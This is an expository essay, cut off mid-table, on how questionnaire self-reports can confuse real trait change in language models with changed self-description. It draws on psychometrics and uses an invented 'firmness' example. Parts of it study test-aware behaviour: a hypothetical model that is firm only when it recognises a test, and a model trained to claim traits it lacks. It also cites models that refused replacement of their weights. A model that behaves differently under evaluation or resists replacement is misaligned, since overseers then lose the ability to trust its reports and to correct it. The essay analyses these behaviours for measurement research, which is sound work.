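# Measuring change in AI systems by questionnaire when training shapes the answers

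## What a questionnaire score means when the respondent is a language model

Psychologists have long measured personality by asking people to rate statements about themselves. Researchers have recently given the same kind of questionnaire to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and compared scores across models and across versions of the same model. A model's answer to a question about its own traits, states or likely behaviour is called a self-report.

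Developers also train models towards particular traits, such as being warmer or less quick to agree with users. They can give a model the same questionnaire before and after training to see whether the training worked. But the training acts on the same network that produces the questionnaire answers, so it can change how the model describes itself as well as how it behaves. A higher score may reflect a changed disposition, a changed self-description, or both.

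This example uses an invented model, questionnaire and scores. A developer wants a model to be firmer, meaning that it holds its position when a user disagrees but gives no reason. The developer writes a short firmness questionnaire and gives it to the model before and after training.

### Items, ratings and the trait behind them

The statements on a questionnaire are its items. An item for a language model might read "When a user objects without giving a reason, I tend to keep my answer", and the respondent rates it on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists also call the whole set of items a scale. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) reports that ratings with two or three points are less reliable than ratings with five to seven, and that the gain levels off after seven.

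A questionnaire's items are meant to measure a trait, which is a lasting disposition. Researchers cannot observe a trait directly, so they have to infer it. For example, they can watch a model keep or drop a claim in one conversation, but firmness is whatever makes the model likely to keep its claims across such conversations in general. A single item is a poor basis for this inference because any one wording has its own quirks. These quirks partly cancel over several items, so the usual score is an average. Some researchers give more weight to the items that relate most strongly to the trait, but Boateng and colleagues think this generally makes little difference.

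Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, such as "I tend to change my answer when a user tells me it is wrong", where agreement means less firmness. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the rating on these items from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, trace the use of such items to an early suggestion that half the items should refer to the opposite pole, to expose respondents who agree with any statement. A respondent who answers 4 to everything scores 4.0 if no item is reversed and 3.0 if half of them are, so reversing half the items removes the inflation. But a 3.0 can then come from either middling firmness or indiscriminate agreement, and the researcher has to look at the separate items to find out which.

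Reverse-worded items often lower the agreement among items. Researchers have usually blamed inattentive or confused respondents for this. Elek and colleagues are less sure, because a person of average height can sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". Likewise, a model that keeps its answer in about half of its disputes could disagree with both of the firmness items above without contradicting itself.

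### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable to the extent that it gives similar scores when repeated under the same conditions. It is valid to the extent that its scores reflect the trait the researcher set out to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid, but validity requires some reliability, because a score that varies widely at random cannot track a trait closely.

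Suppose three further invented models take the firmness questionnaire twice and score 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 both times, so the scores are perfectly reliable. The researcher then runs a few hundred conversations with each model in which a user disagrees without giving a reason. The models keep their position in 40%, 70% and 40% of these conversations, respectively. The model with the highest score gives way as often as the model with the lowest, and the correlation between score and conduct is zero. The questionnaire measures something very stable about these models other than firmness.

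Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 rating items about behaviors specific to language models, such as hedging or refusing harmless requests. Scores on the five traits found in the answers were almost identical between the two halves of the runs (correlations of .965 or higher). But Contreras also tested the same tendencies with short scenarios that offered four possible replies, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items (average correlation −.07). Scores on the rating items were also barely related to what human raters saw in the models' conversations.

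High agreement across runs means less for a model than for a person. People who take a test twice, some months apart, have had time to forget their first answers, and their mood may have changed. A model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its output, stay the same between runs, so repeating the test measures little more than the randomness in how the model picks its words.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, was more encouraging. It tested 18 models, all now old, and found stronger evidence of reliability and validity in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But much of the evidence for validity consisted of correlations between one questionnaire and others, which a model that describes itself consistently could produce even if the description were inaccurate.

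### How a model takes a questionnaire

Contreras, for example, gave the model each item in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Contreras first asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 in a fixed format and said that there were no correct answers, then presented the statement and asked the model to rate how well it described the model's typical behaviour. Because a model draws its words from a probability distribution, the same item can get a 3 on one occasion and a 4 on the next, so Contreras gave every item to every model 30 times and took the mean.

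The wording of the items also matters. Contreras's items describe observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings, and they leave out "always" and "never" because absolute statements draw the same answer every time. One item comes close to measuring firmness. It is about whether the model tends to express agreement with opinions it disagrees with, and it would be a reverse-worded item on a firmness questionnaire.

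Some models' interfaces expose the probabilities themselves, and then the researcher can skip the sampling and compute the expected answer:

item score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Here p(4) is the probability that the model answers 4, and so on. With probabilities of .05, .15, .40, .35 and .05 for the five options, the item scores 3.2. For the seven models on which Contreras could use both methods, the results correlated at .999. The methods may agree less well in other cases. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) also read answers from probabilities, and they note in *The Unsampled Truth* that a model's first-word probabilities can diverge from the answers it writes out. When a model reasons at length before it answers, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it happens to have produced, so repeated sampling seems safer.

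Other researchers vary the context around the item. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) keeps the items in the order of the original test and repeats the whole battery over independent runs. *Don't Ask* (2026) adds a single question to the end of an ongoing conversation, computes the expected digit between 0 and 9, and removes the question before the conversation continues. This procedure is better suited to measuring passing states than lasting traits.

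Studies also differ in what they count as a respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues placed short biographies before the items, which turned one model into many simulated people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats each model as one individual. A comparison before and after training has to use something closer to the second approach, and its respondents are two checkpoints, versions of the same model saved at different points in its training.

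Whatever the procedure, the wording has to stay the same between measurements. Schwager and colleagues gave 13 small open models (up to 14 billion weights) many equivalent versions of personality items, varying the instruction, the phrasing and the answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. For most of the models, the answer distributions from two equivalent prompts were on average between half a point and a full point apart on a five-point scale. The mean answer to an item can move by at most this distance, and shifts on different items may cancel in the total score. Larger models' answers may vary less with wording. Still, a developer who reworded the instruction between two measurements could produce a fair part of a one-point change without any training.

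### How training reaches the answers

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers train the model on example conversations and then reinforce the replies that people or other models judge better, until a general predictor of text behaves like an assistant with a recognisable manner. Training for a trait such as firmness usually happens during post-training.

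One way to raise a model's firmness score is to reward firm behaviour. The developer collects conversations in which a user pushes back without giving a reason, and rewards replies that hold the position. These conversations need not include any description of the model. If they don't and the questionnaire score still rises, the model's self-description has changed without direct training on it.

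A developer can also reward statements that the model makes about itself. For example, when asked whether it gives in to pressure, the model might get a high rating for replying that it doesn't change its answer just because someone insists. Such statements are nearly identical to the questionnaire items, so I expect rewarding them to raise the score even if the model gives in as often as before.

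The remaining possibility is to train on documents that describe the model, such as articles or product pages that present it as firm. The model can learn this as it learns other facts and answer the questionnaire accordingly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that changed an assistant's apparent beliefs with synthetic documents implying that AI assistants held those beliefs.

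Real post-training tends to mix training on behaviour with training on self-description. Maiya and colleagues gave three open models eleven different characters, one of them a flatterer that always agrees with the user, roughly the opposite of firm. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A teacher model replied to a set of prompts with those statements as its instructions, and the model in training replied without them. The first stage trained the model on behaviour by making replies like the teacher's more likely and replies like its own less likely. The second stage trained it on 12,000 texts it had generated after the first, 10,000 of which were reflections on its own character, including Wikipedia-style biographies. A questionnaire given only before the first stage and after the second could not show which stage had changed the score.

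Training a model on self-descriptions can also change its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on question-and-answer pairs about what the word "I" refers to, and filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference or an intention. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely, on average, to reject a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy. The models made these choices in written scenarios with nothing really at stake, so they fall short of actual conduct, but the training text had not recommended any of them. Knowing that a developer trained a model on self-descriptions therefore doesn't tell us whether only its self-descriptions changed.

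The developer in the firmness example used the same prompt both times and took 30 samples per item. The table below shows invented results. It lists the ratings of reverse-worded items as the model gave them, but the bottom row averages all the items after reversing those ratings.

| Item | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| When a user objects without giving a reason, I tend to keep my answer. | 3.2 | 4.5 |
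| I tend to stand by a conclusion when a user simply repeats that it is wrong. | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| I tend to change my answer when a user tells me it is wrong. (reversed) | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| I tend to withdraw a claim once a user sounds annoyed by it. (reversed) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Firmness score | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The 1.2-point rise is too large to be sampling luck. If single answers to an item scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is roughly 0.1. The prompt didn't change, which leaves the training as the cause. The developer wants to know how much of the rise is a change in firmness.

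## Genuine change and changed self-description

Organisational researchers faced the developer's problem in the 1970s, when they used questionnaires to judge whether training programmes and redesigned jobs had worked. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager argued in 1976 that a difference between two sets of ratings can come from three kinds of change, which they called alpha, beta and gamma. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes the original definitions and compares statistical methods for telling the three kinds apart.

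### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Alpha change is a change in the level of a trait, measured on a scale that stays fixed. If the model rates itself as firmer because it now gives in less often, the rise in its rating is alpha change.

Beta change is a change in how the respondent uses the scale. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) describes a respondent who rates a behaviour 2 at first and later rates identical behaviour 3. Suppose the model keeps its answer in half of its disputes and rates its firmness 3. Training then exposes it to thousands of conversations in which other assistants give in at the first objection. By comparison, keeping half its answers may look fairly firm, and the model rates itself 4 although its conduct has not changed.

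Bedeian and colleagues also discuss a simpler version, in which every rating shifts by the same amount, so a 2 becomes a 3. The invented firmness results rule this out, because ratings of the reverse-worded items fell by about as much as the other ratings rose. The results could still reflect a lower standard for what counts as firm, since a model with a lower standard would agree more with "I tend to keep my answer" and less with "I tend to change my answer".

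Gamma change is a change in what the respondent takes the trait to be. Before training, the model might read the firmness items as covering every dispute, including those where the user is right and explains why. After training, it might read them as covering only disputes where the user gives no reason. The scores of 3.0 and 4.2 would then measure different things, and the developer could learn very little from the difference between them. A programme may still aim for gamma change. Bedeian and colleagues mention managers who have to rate their subordinates on "peer leadership" and first need a common understanding of the term. Similarly, a developer may want the model to learn the difference between firmness and stubbornness, although the 1.2-point rise wouldn't measure whether it had.

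Bedeian and colleagues define alpha change as whatever change in ratings remains once the researcher has ruled out gamma and beta change. This is reasonable for employees if those who understand the question and the scale as they did before will report what they see in themselves, but it is risky for a trained model. Suppose a developer rewards a model for saying "I keep my answer when a user objects". The model may still define firmness as it did before and give other assistants' conversations the same firmness ratings, so that only its claim about itself has changed. A researcher using Bedeian and colleagues' definition would class this as alpha change, even though the original definition requires "a variation in the level of some existential state" and the model is no firmer than before.

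True change is the effect of training on the trait. Reporting shift is any effect training has on the score other than by changing the trait. It includes beta change, gamma change, claims the model has learned to make about itself, and a new habit of agreeing with every item. Both can occur in the same model, and they can move the score in opposite directions.

### Response shift

Howard and colleagues arrived at a similar idea in education and named it response shift in 1979. As Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) recount in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, people who had taken a course meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the course had helped. Howard's group concluded that the participants' internal standard had changed because they had learned to recognise dogmatism, and that their first ratings had been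 too low.

A control group doesn't solve this problem. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that even properly controlled experiments can mislead when the intervention changes the standard by which people judge themselves. The control group, which did not have the intervention, still uses the old standard. A developer who compares the firmness-trained model with a copy trained on something unrelated has the same problem.

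Howard's remedy was to ask people, right after the second questionnaire, to rate how they had been before the course. They then use the same standard for both ratings. This works poorly for language models, because a trained model normally has no memory of its earlier conversations to judge. But the developer, unlike Howard, can give the earlier respondent any new test, because the checkpoint from before training is still on disk.

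Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, brought the concept into medicine, where seriously ill patients sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. They described three routes to such a result, which Vanier and colleagues illustrate:

- **Recalibration.** A patient rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, the patient rates the same back pain 3.
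- **Reprioritisation.** After a car crash that leaves permanent motor deficits, relationships come to count for more in a person's quality of life than physical functioning.
- **Reconceptualisation.** After a depression, a person comes to think of exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously counted it as physical.

As Vanier points out in the supplement to the 2021 paper, recalibration corresponds to beta change, and the other two are both kinds of gamma change. Reprioritisation could affect firmness, for example, because the trait covers both standing by facts and standing by refusals. A model trained on factual disputes might give facts more weight when it answers a general item.

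Vanier and colleagues no longer treat the three routes as response shift itself. They regard them as possible causes, and define response shift as the effect that occurs when the change in the trait doesn't fully explain the change in the score. In terms of the firmness example, their formal version is:

P(score change | firmness change) ≠ P(score change | firmness change, other variables)

Each side is a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". If many trained models rose in firmness by the same amount, but those also trained on self-descriptions gained more points than the rest, then the change in firmness is not enough to predict the change in score, and the inequality holds.

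In the paper's causal model, an illness can produce response shift by affecting a patient's answers directly or by setting off coping that changes how the patient answers. But coping can also change the answers by improving the patient's life. That change is not response shift, even though coping is a psychological process.

Response shift is narrower than reporting shift. Vanier and colleagues assume that it comes from a change in what the self-evaluation means to the respondent. They treat the habit of agreeing with any statement as a separate problem because it does not depend on an item's content. They also separate response shift from random error. Repetition averages out random error but not response shift, so asking the model each item 30 times only gives a more precise estimate of a score that still includes the shift.

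### Faking and errors in self-knowledge

Someone who fakes a questionnaire knows the accurate answer but gives another to make an impression. Their standards and concepts need not change. One sign of faking is answers that depend on the audience. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus (1984) separated impression management, which is aimed at an audience, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering account. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when respondents answered publicly instead of anonymously. A respondent whose standard has changed has no such reason to answer differently in private.

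An error in self-knowledge is a sincere but wrong answer. It distorts a comparison over time only when training changes the error. A model that overrates its firmness by 0.8 points both before and after training still shows the right change. But suppose an accurate rating would rise from 3.0 to 3.5 while training reduces the overrating from 0.8 points to 0.1. The score then falls from 3.8 to 3.6, although the model has become firmer. *Back to the future* (2020) describes this pattern among people in training programmes, whose self-ratings can drop even though their abilities have improved.

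When training has taught a model to call itself firm, it is hard to tell whether the model is faking or mistaken, because its questionnaire answers are the same in both cases. To call it faking, we would need evidence that the model represents the accurate answer somewhere but gives a different one. To call it an error, we would need evidence that the model treats the claim as true elsewhere, for example when it predicts what it will do in a dispute.

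### What could change in a model

All these definitions presuppose a trait that exists apart from the answers. Such a trait can be defined for a language model in at least three ways, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether training has changed it.

The first is a disposition to behave in certain ways across situations. For firmness, it can be written as a weighted average:

firmness = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

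Here h₁ is the probability that the model holds its position in one kind of dispute, such as one about a historical date with an annoyed user, and the weight w₁ is that kind's share of all the disputes that matter. On this account, a change is genuine if the weighted average rises, including in kinds of dispute that were not in the training. Researchers can check this by observing the model, and users would notice it too. The weakness is that someone has to choose the kinds of dispute and their weights, and a different choice can change the verdict.

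On a second account, a change is genuine if an internal state that drives the behaviour has changed and the new conduct results from it. Such a state might be a pattern in the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to each word. For example, two models might each hold their position in 80% of disputes, one because training has weakened its pull towards agreeing with the user, and the other because it has stopped taking account of anything the user writes after its first answer. They behave alike as long as users give no reasons, but the second will also ignore a good argument. The internal account separates these models, whereas the behavioural account does so only if the researcher includes users who give reasons. However, there may be no single state to find, because a model's firmness could come from many small changes spread over the network.

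On the third account, the trait is a stable self-description, so the model has changed if it now describes itself as firm across different wordings, contexts and challenges. A single higher score is not enough. This account has some plausibility because post-training gives an assistant a character, and the character's view of itself may guide what it does, as it seemed to in Hao and Ho's experiments on what a model takes "I" to mean. Stability makes the measure reliable, but Contreras's rating items showed that even a very stable self-description can be a poor guide to conduct.

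### Four trained models

Suppose a developer makes four copies of a model and trains each one differently. The original model scores 3.0 on the firmness questionnaire and holds its position in 40% of ordinary disputes. All the results in this example are invented.

| Training and result | Score after | Holds position in ordinary use | Changed disposition? | Changed internal state? | Changed self-description? |
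|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to say it is firm | 4.2 | 40% | No | No | Yes, if stable |
| Trained only on firm behaviour | 3.1 | 80% | Yes | Probably | No |
| Trained on documents calling it firm, then acts so | 4.2 | 70% | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Firm only when it recognises a test | 4.2 | 40% | Hardly | Partly | Unclear |

The copy trained only to say that it is firm is the clearest case of reporting shift. Whatever makes it give way is intact, so its firmness has not changed on either the behavioural or the internal account. A supporter of the self-description account has to say that the model became firmer, even to a user who had just watched it abandon a correct answer. The case depends on the 40% figure, though, since training on self-descriptions can also change behaviour.

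For the copy trained on firm behaviour, the self-description errs in the other direction, by understating the change. The copy's conduct has changed a great deal, but its score has risen by only 0.1 points. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would conclude that the training had failed. The training conversations never mentioned the model's character, so a description it learned earlier, perhaps from the many texts that portray AI assistants as eager to please, could have survived them.

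Where a disposition came from doesn't settle whether a model has it, so the document-trained copy's firmness can be real even if the model acts firm only because it read that it is. People, too, sometimes grow into a description that others give them. The copy's change resembles the path Vanier and colleagues describe in which coping changes a patient's life, and the patient's answers change as a result. The origin does matter for how long the firmness lasts. If the firmness depends on the model's picture of itself, an instruction that calls the model flexible and accommodating might undo it, and the developer could try that. Part of the 1.2-point rise in the score may also be reporting shift, because the documents could have raised the score directly as well as through the real change in conduct.

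The copy that is firm only in tests is a problem for behavioural measures as well. It holds its position in 90% of the disputes it recognises as tests and in 40% of all others. If tests make up 1% of its conversations, the weighted average is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 40% = 40.5%, which is practically no change. A researcher who staged disputes and failed to disguise them would measure something near 90% and find that the behaviour agreed with the questionnaire. On the internal account, what the model does once it detects a test has changed, but what drives its ordinary conduct has not. Its self-description may also depend on recognising a test, since a questionnaire is easy to recognise. The pattern resembles impression management, but it could arise without any aim to impress, for example if all the firm examples in training happened to look like tests.

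For firmness, the behavioural account gives the most sensible verdicts on these four cases, because the developer defined firmness as something the model does when a user disagrees. Internal states are still useful as evidence of how the model would act in disputes that nobody has tested. A self-description is also evidence, to the extent that it has predicted the model's conduct.

### The objection that saying is doing

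A sceptic can reply that the whole distinction rests on a picture borrowed from people, who have a private life behind their words. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model acts only by producing output.
2. A trait of a language model is therefore a disposition to produce certain outputs in certain contexts.
3. An answer to a questionnaire item is an output in a context.
4. Training that changes the answers therefore changes one of the model's dispositions.
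5. The same network produces all the outputs in the same way, so there is no principled line between outputs that make up a trait and outputs that only describe it.

Conclusion: a changed self-description is a changed trait, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two training produced.

Premise 1 is close enough to the truth, because even a model that runs programs or sends emails does so by writing commands. Someone who holds the internal account will reject premise 2, because they take the trait to be the state behind the outputs. Someone who holds the behavioural account will accept it, so the objection is mainly to that account. Premises 3 and 4 also seem right. The copy that learned only to call itself firm did acquire a new disposition to call itself firm.

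The argument fails at premise 5, because outputs can share a source and still belong to different traits. If a man often says he is punctual but usually arrives late, one brain produces both the claims and the late arrivals, but punctuality is about the arrivals. Likewise, firmness is about how a system behaves in conversations where a user disagrees without giving a reason. Filling in a questionnaire is not such a conversation, so the distinction between a change in firmness and a change in self-description follows from the definition of firmness and does not require a hidden inner life.

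A developer who reports that training made a model firmer is predicting how it will behave outside the questionnaire. A customer who buys the model expects it to stand by a correct answer when someone insists the answer is wrong. The prediction can fail while the questionnaire score stays high. Contreras found that self-descriptions and conduct can diverge widely, so ignoring the distinction between them can do harm.

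Even if the objection is right, a developer who uses a definition to draw the line has to state it before looking at the results, and some items will be borderline, such as Contreras's short scenarios with four possible replies. A model that picks "I would keep my answer" is describing itself, but it is also responding to an imagined dispute.

Some traits, such as modesty and candor about one's limits, also consist partly of how one talks about oneself. If training makes a model describe its abilities more modestly wherever they come up, the model has become more modest in one respect, and its questionnaire answers are a small sample of the trait itself. The developer would still want to know whether the modesty appears outside the questionnaire, but couldn't dismiss the answers as mere description.

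The objection is strongest for traits that concern feelings. Suppose the developer wants the model to be content and trains it until it reports contentment. Researchers can look at its conduct, such as which tasks it chooses or whether it ends unpleasant conversations when it can. But a model could do all this without feeling anything, and training can instil those choices as easily as it can instil the reports. Vanier and colleagues observe that self-reports in general lack an external standard of known accuracy, so respondents serve as their own standard. A researcher can still check a self-rating of firmness against a count of disputes, but there is no obvious equivalent of that count for contentment.

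Health researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Vanier's supplement describes how, when a gravely ill patient reports a good quality of life, some researchers see a distorted measurement and others see a person who has adapted and whose life really is better. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because a patient's own judgement of their life is plausibly part of how well it is going. The self-description account is therefore stronger here than it was for firmness, at least for people. Applying it to a model assumes that there is somebody to do the judging, which the reports alone can't establish.

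None of this shows that saying one is content amounts to being content. It does mean that checking a model's conduct outside the questionnaire, which can establish whether it has become firmer, can establish only whether it now acts content. To find out whether it is content, researchers would need to examine its internal states, and they have not agreed on which state would count as contentment in a language model.

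## Why one questionnaire cannot separate the two

The developer has two explanations for the 1.2-point rise in the firmness score: a firmer model and a changed self-description. Both fit into one equation for the score on a single questionnaire:

Y = α + λη + δZ + ε

Y is the firmness score, and Z is 0 before training and 1 after it. η (eta) is the model's actual firmness, which nobody observes directly. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the score changes when firmness rises by one unit. The reporting shift δ (delta) is how many points training adds to the score by means other than changing firmness. ε (epsilon) is noise that averages zero, such as randomness in the model's word choice. α (alpha) is the score of a model with zero firmness, including any constant error, such as self-ratings that are 0.8 points too high at both checkpoints.

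Suppose firmness is η₀ before training, and training raises it by τ (tau), the true change. The expected scores are then:

before training: α + λη₀

after training: α + λ(η₀ + τ) + δ

difference: λτ + δ

Firmness has no natural unit, so the researcher can choose one. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, do this by setting λ to 1 for one of their measures. With λ = 1, a unit of firmness is the amount that moves the questionnaire score by one point, and the developer's result becomes 1.2 = τ + δ.

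This equation has many solutions. The model may be firmer by 1.2 points with no reporting shift (τ = 1.2, δ = 0), or no firmer at all (τ = 0, δ = 1.2). It may even be firmer by more than 1.2 points (τ = 1.5, δ = −0.3), if training also made it describe itself more modestly. This assumes that α and λ stay the same during training, which researchers can partly check by comparing the separate items.

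### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The noise ε is classical error, which is unrelated to the treatment, while the shift δZ is differential error, which depends on it. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, show that the two behave differently. They started from a real trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre, and simulated 50,000 smaller trials with 54 women in each group.

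When they added classical error, which raised the standard deviation of the readings by 75%, the average estimate stayed at about 6.9. The estimates became less precise, and 38% of the trials missed the effect, compared with about 20% before. They then made the readings 5% too high in the supplement group only, with random noise in both groups. The average estimate rose to 13.3, nearly twice the true effect. If the supplements had done nothing, 48% of such trials would still have found an effect, compared with the accepted false-alarm rate of 5%. A 5% error has such a large effect because it applies to the whole haemoglobin level, about 120 grams per litre, which adds about 6 grams per litre to the estimate.

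### The exclusion condition

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, define error in an outcome as non-differential if the measurement is unrelated to the treatment among cases with the same true outcome. For firmness, this means a trained and an untrained model that are equally firm should get the same score on average. If the trained model scores higher when the two are equally firm, there is a reporting shift.

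Fu and Green make the same requirement a basic assumption of their model. They call the treatment "excludable" if measurement error is independent of it. For the average score, this means δ = 0. If that holds, the difference between the two scores is λτ, and one questionnaire is enough.

Fu and Green warn that the condition may fail if people connect the treatment with the survey. They reanalyse an experiment in which canvassers talked to residents about immigrants. The condition is plausible there because the surveys didn't alert residents to any link with the visit. A developer can't keep targeted training apart from the questionnaire in this way, because the training changes the same weights that produce the answers.

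Another problem is that training can cover the same subject as the questionnaire, as when people taught to eat better are then asked about their diet. Aaby and Siddique (2021) point out in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* that participants may misreport their meals to look compliant, or report them more accurately because they have learned to judge portions. Firmness training overlaps with its questionnaire in a similar way. Even a conversation meant only to teach firm behaviour may contain a reply such as "I'm keeping my answer, because you haven't given a reason to change it", which is almost an item on the questionnaire. There would be much less reason to expect training in arithmetic to shift answers to these items.

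### Four remedies that leave the shift in place

Taking 3,000 samples per item instead of 30 would reduce the standard error of the difference from about 0.1 points to about 0.01, but the developer still wouldn't know either part of λτ + δ. For classical error, Nab and colleagues divide the sample size needed with a perfect measure by the reliability of the actual measure, so a trial that would need 100 patients needs 125 if the reliability is 0.8. Extra patients can't correct differential error, so Nab and colleagues use a separate pilot study that includes both treatments and measures the outcome with both the accurate instrument and the faulty one.

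A more reliable questionnaire doesn't separate the two, because a model that has learned to call itself firm may do so every time. Adding items doesn't help either, because a model that claims to be firm in general scores higher on all of them.

Howard's warning about control groups also applies to an untrained comparison model. Subtracting the comparison model's change removes anything that affected both models, such as an accidental edit to the prompt, but leaves λτ + δ unchanged. Aaby and Siddique simulated the problem, basing their simulations on a trial that measured sodium intake both by interview and from urine samples. In one scenario, the programme truly reduced sodium intake by 22% relative to the control group, but a small additional change in how treated participants reported their diet made the reduction look like 32%.

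Random assignment, the standard way to establish cause and effect, cannot separate the change in firmness from the reporting shift, because training causes both. If a developer starts with 40 copies of a model, chooses 20 at random for firmness training, and finds that the trained copies score higher, the training almost certainly caused the difference, but some or all of it may come from the reporting shift. Fu and Green therefore list random assignment and the exclusion condition as separate assumptions, since the first can hold without the second.

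In the dictator game, an economics experiment, one player decides how much of $10 to give to another. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, imagine a player who would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. The player instead gives $5 when the recipient knows, guessing that the experimenter wants generosity, and nothing when the recipient doesn't know, guessing that the experimenter wants selfishness. An experiment that randomly assigned such players to the two conditions would find a $5 effect of the recipient's knowledge, although the true effect is zero.

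Medical trials also use blinding, which keeps patients and assessors from knowing who received the treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) cites a large review that found bigger effects on subjective outcomes in trials with poor or no blinding, but warns that differential error can remain even when blinding works. A developer can leave any mention of the training out of the questionnaire prompt, but this doesn't undo the training's effect on the model's weights.

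### Bounds on the true change

A developer who can't assume that δ is zero may still be able to put bounds on it. Suppose there is good reason to think that the reporting shift lies between 0 and 0.9 points. With λ = 1, the true change is 1.2 − δ, so it lies between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The model has become firmer, though possibly by only a quarter of the measured change. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.1 to 1.4 points.

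The conclusion is only as reliable as the limits set on δ. The range for τ would include zero if δ could be as large as 1.2, and would extend up to 1.4 if δ could be as low as −0.2. A developer unwilling to name any limits can at least state that a reporting shift would have to reach 1.2 points to explain the whole result, and let readers judge whether that is plausible.

VanderWeele and Li recommend much the same for yes-or-no outcomes, using ratios instead of differences. Suppose trained models are twice as likely as untrained ones to call themselves firm, and that training could by itself make this claim at most 1.5 times as likely, both among models that are firm and among those that aren't. If training doesn't make models less firm, trained models must then be at least 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33 times as likely as untrained ones to be firm. If training had no effect on firmness, it would have to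 make the claim at least twice as likely among firm models or among the others to produce this result.

### How economists find the limits

De Quidt and colleagues wanted to set limits using data. They studied experimenter demand, the tendency of participants to do what they think the researcher wants. They deliberately pushed participants in both directions and measured how much their behavior changed. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, including dictator games, investment decisions and a typing task.

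In the weak version, the instructions told some participants that the researchers expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected less. In the strong version, the instructions told one group that they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing more, and told the other group the same about choosing less. The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and 0.6 with the strong wording.

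The same instructions can put bounds on a treatment effect. In the typing task, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for one cent per 100 points. The bounds on the effect of pay are:

lowest effect = paid group told "less" − unpaid group told "more"

highest effect = paid group told "more" − unpaid group told "less"

The effect of pay lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak wording, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong wording. Both ranges exclude zero, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

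The method needs two assumptions. The first, Monotonicity, is that asking people for more doesn't make them give less, and asking for less doesn't make them give more. De Quidt and colleagues tested this by having people do a task twice, the second time with a strong instruction. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The second, Bounding, is that the answer people would give without any such pressure lies between the "more" answer and the "less" answer. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody observes that answer. De Quidt and colleagues argue that an explicit statement of what they expect is probably stronger than any hint in a typical experiment, but they note that Bounding could fail if the instruction changes what participants would naturally do.

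### Would a prompt bound a shift produced by training?

Prompts can change models' answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 invented personalities and asked them to answer a personality questionnaire either honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated single statements, the instruction to impress shifted their answers strongly towards the flattering ones. The shift was much smaller when they had to choose between two equally flattering statements. That format could limit a general bias towards flattering answers, but a model that had learned to call itself firm could still choose the firm statement in every pair.

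The evidence on Monotonicity is mixed. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Some prompts gave the model a reason to look good or bad by presenting the test as part of a job application or a court evaluation. Most models' scores moved in the expected direction, but the shifts for psychopathy were weaker and less consistent. Explicit instructions to look bad had much larger effects than the context alone.

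These experiments change the prompt and leave the weights alone, whereas δ comes from a change in the weights. To see why this matters, take the invented copy that a developer trained only to say it is firm. Its score rose from 3.0 to 4.2, but it gives way as often as before, so its true change is zero. Suppose the developer now tells both checkpoints to expect either low or high firmness ratings:

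| Checkpoint | Told to expect low ratings | No such instruction | Told to expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
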